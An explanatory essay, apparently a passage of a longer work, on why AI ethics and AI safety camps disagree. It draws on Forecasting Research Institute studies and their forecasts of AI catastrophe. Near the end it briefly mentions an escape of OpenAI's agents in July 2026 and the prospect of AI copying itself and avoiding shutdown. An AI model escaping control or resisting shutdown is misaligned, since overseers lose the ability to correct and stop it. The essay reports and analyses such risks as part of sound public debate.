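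Some of the most bitter arguments have been between people who all think that companies are handling AI badly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotypes to show how misleading they are. The stereotypes are that "AI ethics" cares about present harms such as biased decisions, mistreated workers and the concentration of power, and that "AI safety", or "alignment", cares only about superintelligent machines.

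People on the ethics side complain that safety researchers give probabilities without evidence, come from a narrow and privileged group, and attract money and officials' attention that should go to people AI is already hurting. Some also have a personal grievance because their careers suffered when they criticised AI, sometimes at companies that now pay for research on extinction. People on the safety side complain that their critics rely on insults instead of arguments and dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". They worry that fixing present harms while ignoring the larger danger would be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

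Bristow and colleagues think one of the main differences is about probability. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build machines they can't control, while ethics researchers mostly think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also tend to differ. Safety researchers often want to help as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off now.

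The disagreement about probability also affects whether people trust each other. People who think the danger is negligible will struggle to see why an intelligent person would spend a career on it, and may suspect a hidden motive such as money, status or a strange ideology. Those who think the danger is obvious will wonder how an intelligent person could deny it, and may settle on vanity or fear. Both look for motives because the other person's belief seems unreasonable to them, and they might not need to if they knew what evidence that person found convincing.

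Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms is a factual question, and the answer could differ between newspaper readers and governments. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that such talk doesn't make readers care less about present harms. The evidence from governments in late 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI (which President Trump has since revoked) covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. But at Britain's international summit on AI safety that November, three of the four discussions of risks were about catastrophic dangers, and the fourth was about harms to society such as threats to democracy and human rights.

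Funding for work on present harms did not collapse either. Ten American foundations announced that month that they would give more than $200 million to it. We can't tell whether they would have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Knowing whether concern about extinction takes attention from other causes wouldn't end the dispute. A 10% chance of AI killing everyone within decades would deserve attention even if other causes lost some, while a one-in-a-billion chance would deserve very little even if they lost none. Arguing about distraction lets both sides avoid the harder question of how likely the catastrophe is.

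The two sides could also cooperate without answering that question. Bristow and colleagues find that both groups want stronger regulation, distrust the companies' promises, and blame competition and weak accountability for much of the harm. A law that let independent experts inspect AI models could help uncover biased decisions and dangerous capabilities.

### Eight weeks of trying to agree

The speakers in Toronto had one evening to win over an audience. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on the question that divides them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome.

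Eleven participants were sceptical about existential risk from AI. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other 11 participants were experts concerned about the risk. Both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

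| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

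Each group's estimate moved towards the other's by about a fifth of its starting value, but the concerned group's estimate was still 167 times as high. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

The table shows how easily someone could misjudge the sceptics. They were as confident as the concerned group that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work this century. They also saw a 30% chance that it would eventually do terrible damage, and many found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. But they expected humans to stay in charge for about four more centuries, so they could take the danger seriously without feeling any need to act this year.

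According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Different starting points lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group observed that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

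The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. But the concerned group could use the same calculation. They began the summary of their own position by saying that survival requires many things to go right. If humanity needs ten independent safeguards to work, and each is 90% likely to, its chance of survival is also about 35%. So the groups disagreed about whether extinction or survival depends on a long chain of events.

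Rosenberg and colleagues judged that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. However, a commenter on the results said the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the point about survival. If the commenter is right, the sceptics didn't convey what their opponents considered their first argument, even after 80 hours of work.

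The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

No one could have expected a single question to change the estimates much more. If people expect a future discovery to raise their estimate on average, they should raise it now. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 0.12% and see a 5% chance that METR will make the alarming finding. If that finding would raise their estimate to 1%, not getting it must lower their estimate to about 0.07%. Even after the alarming finding, their estimate would be far below 20%.

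The project was small, and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended some of the concerned participants. The figures therefore don't represent all sceptics or everyone worried about AI, but they show that people can spend weeks listening to each other in good faith and still disagree enormously. For both groups, one very informative question was whether others on their own side would change their minds, so social ties may partly explain the disagreement.

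### What later forecasts add

The project followed a larger tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but that neither side changed the other's views much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. Across four tests of AI's abilities, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical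 Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. It is a weaker reason to reject their low estimates of catastrophe, since the sceptics in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI this century but doubted that it would lead to disaster. Across all 38 questions, including some on green hydrogen and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who made better short-term forecasts didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk.

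The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may be more relevant, because the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The incident doesn't show that AI can copy itself freely or resist being shut down. But asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether the sceptics have changed their minds as they said they would.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) in May and June 2026, just before that incident. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median member of the public said 35%. So superforecasters can be more worried than experts about serious harm from AI, even though those in the earlier projects were far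 less worried than experts about the end of humanity.

The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe here means one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before that many people died, much as LeCun had expected engineers to stop if they couldn't make AI safe. Future surveys could ask separately how likely a catastrophe is if nobody responds to the warnings, and how likely someone is to respond. The answers would show whether respondents disagree about how dangerous AI is or about how people will react to the danger.
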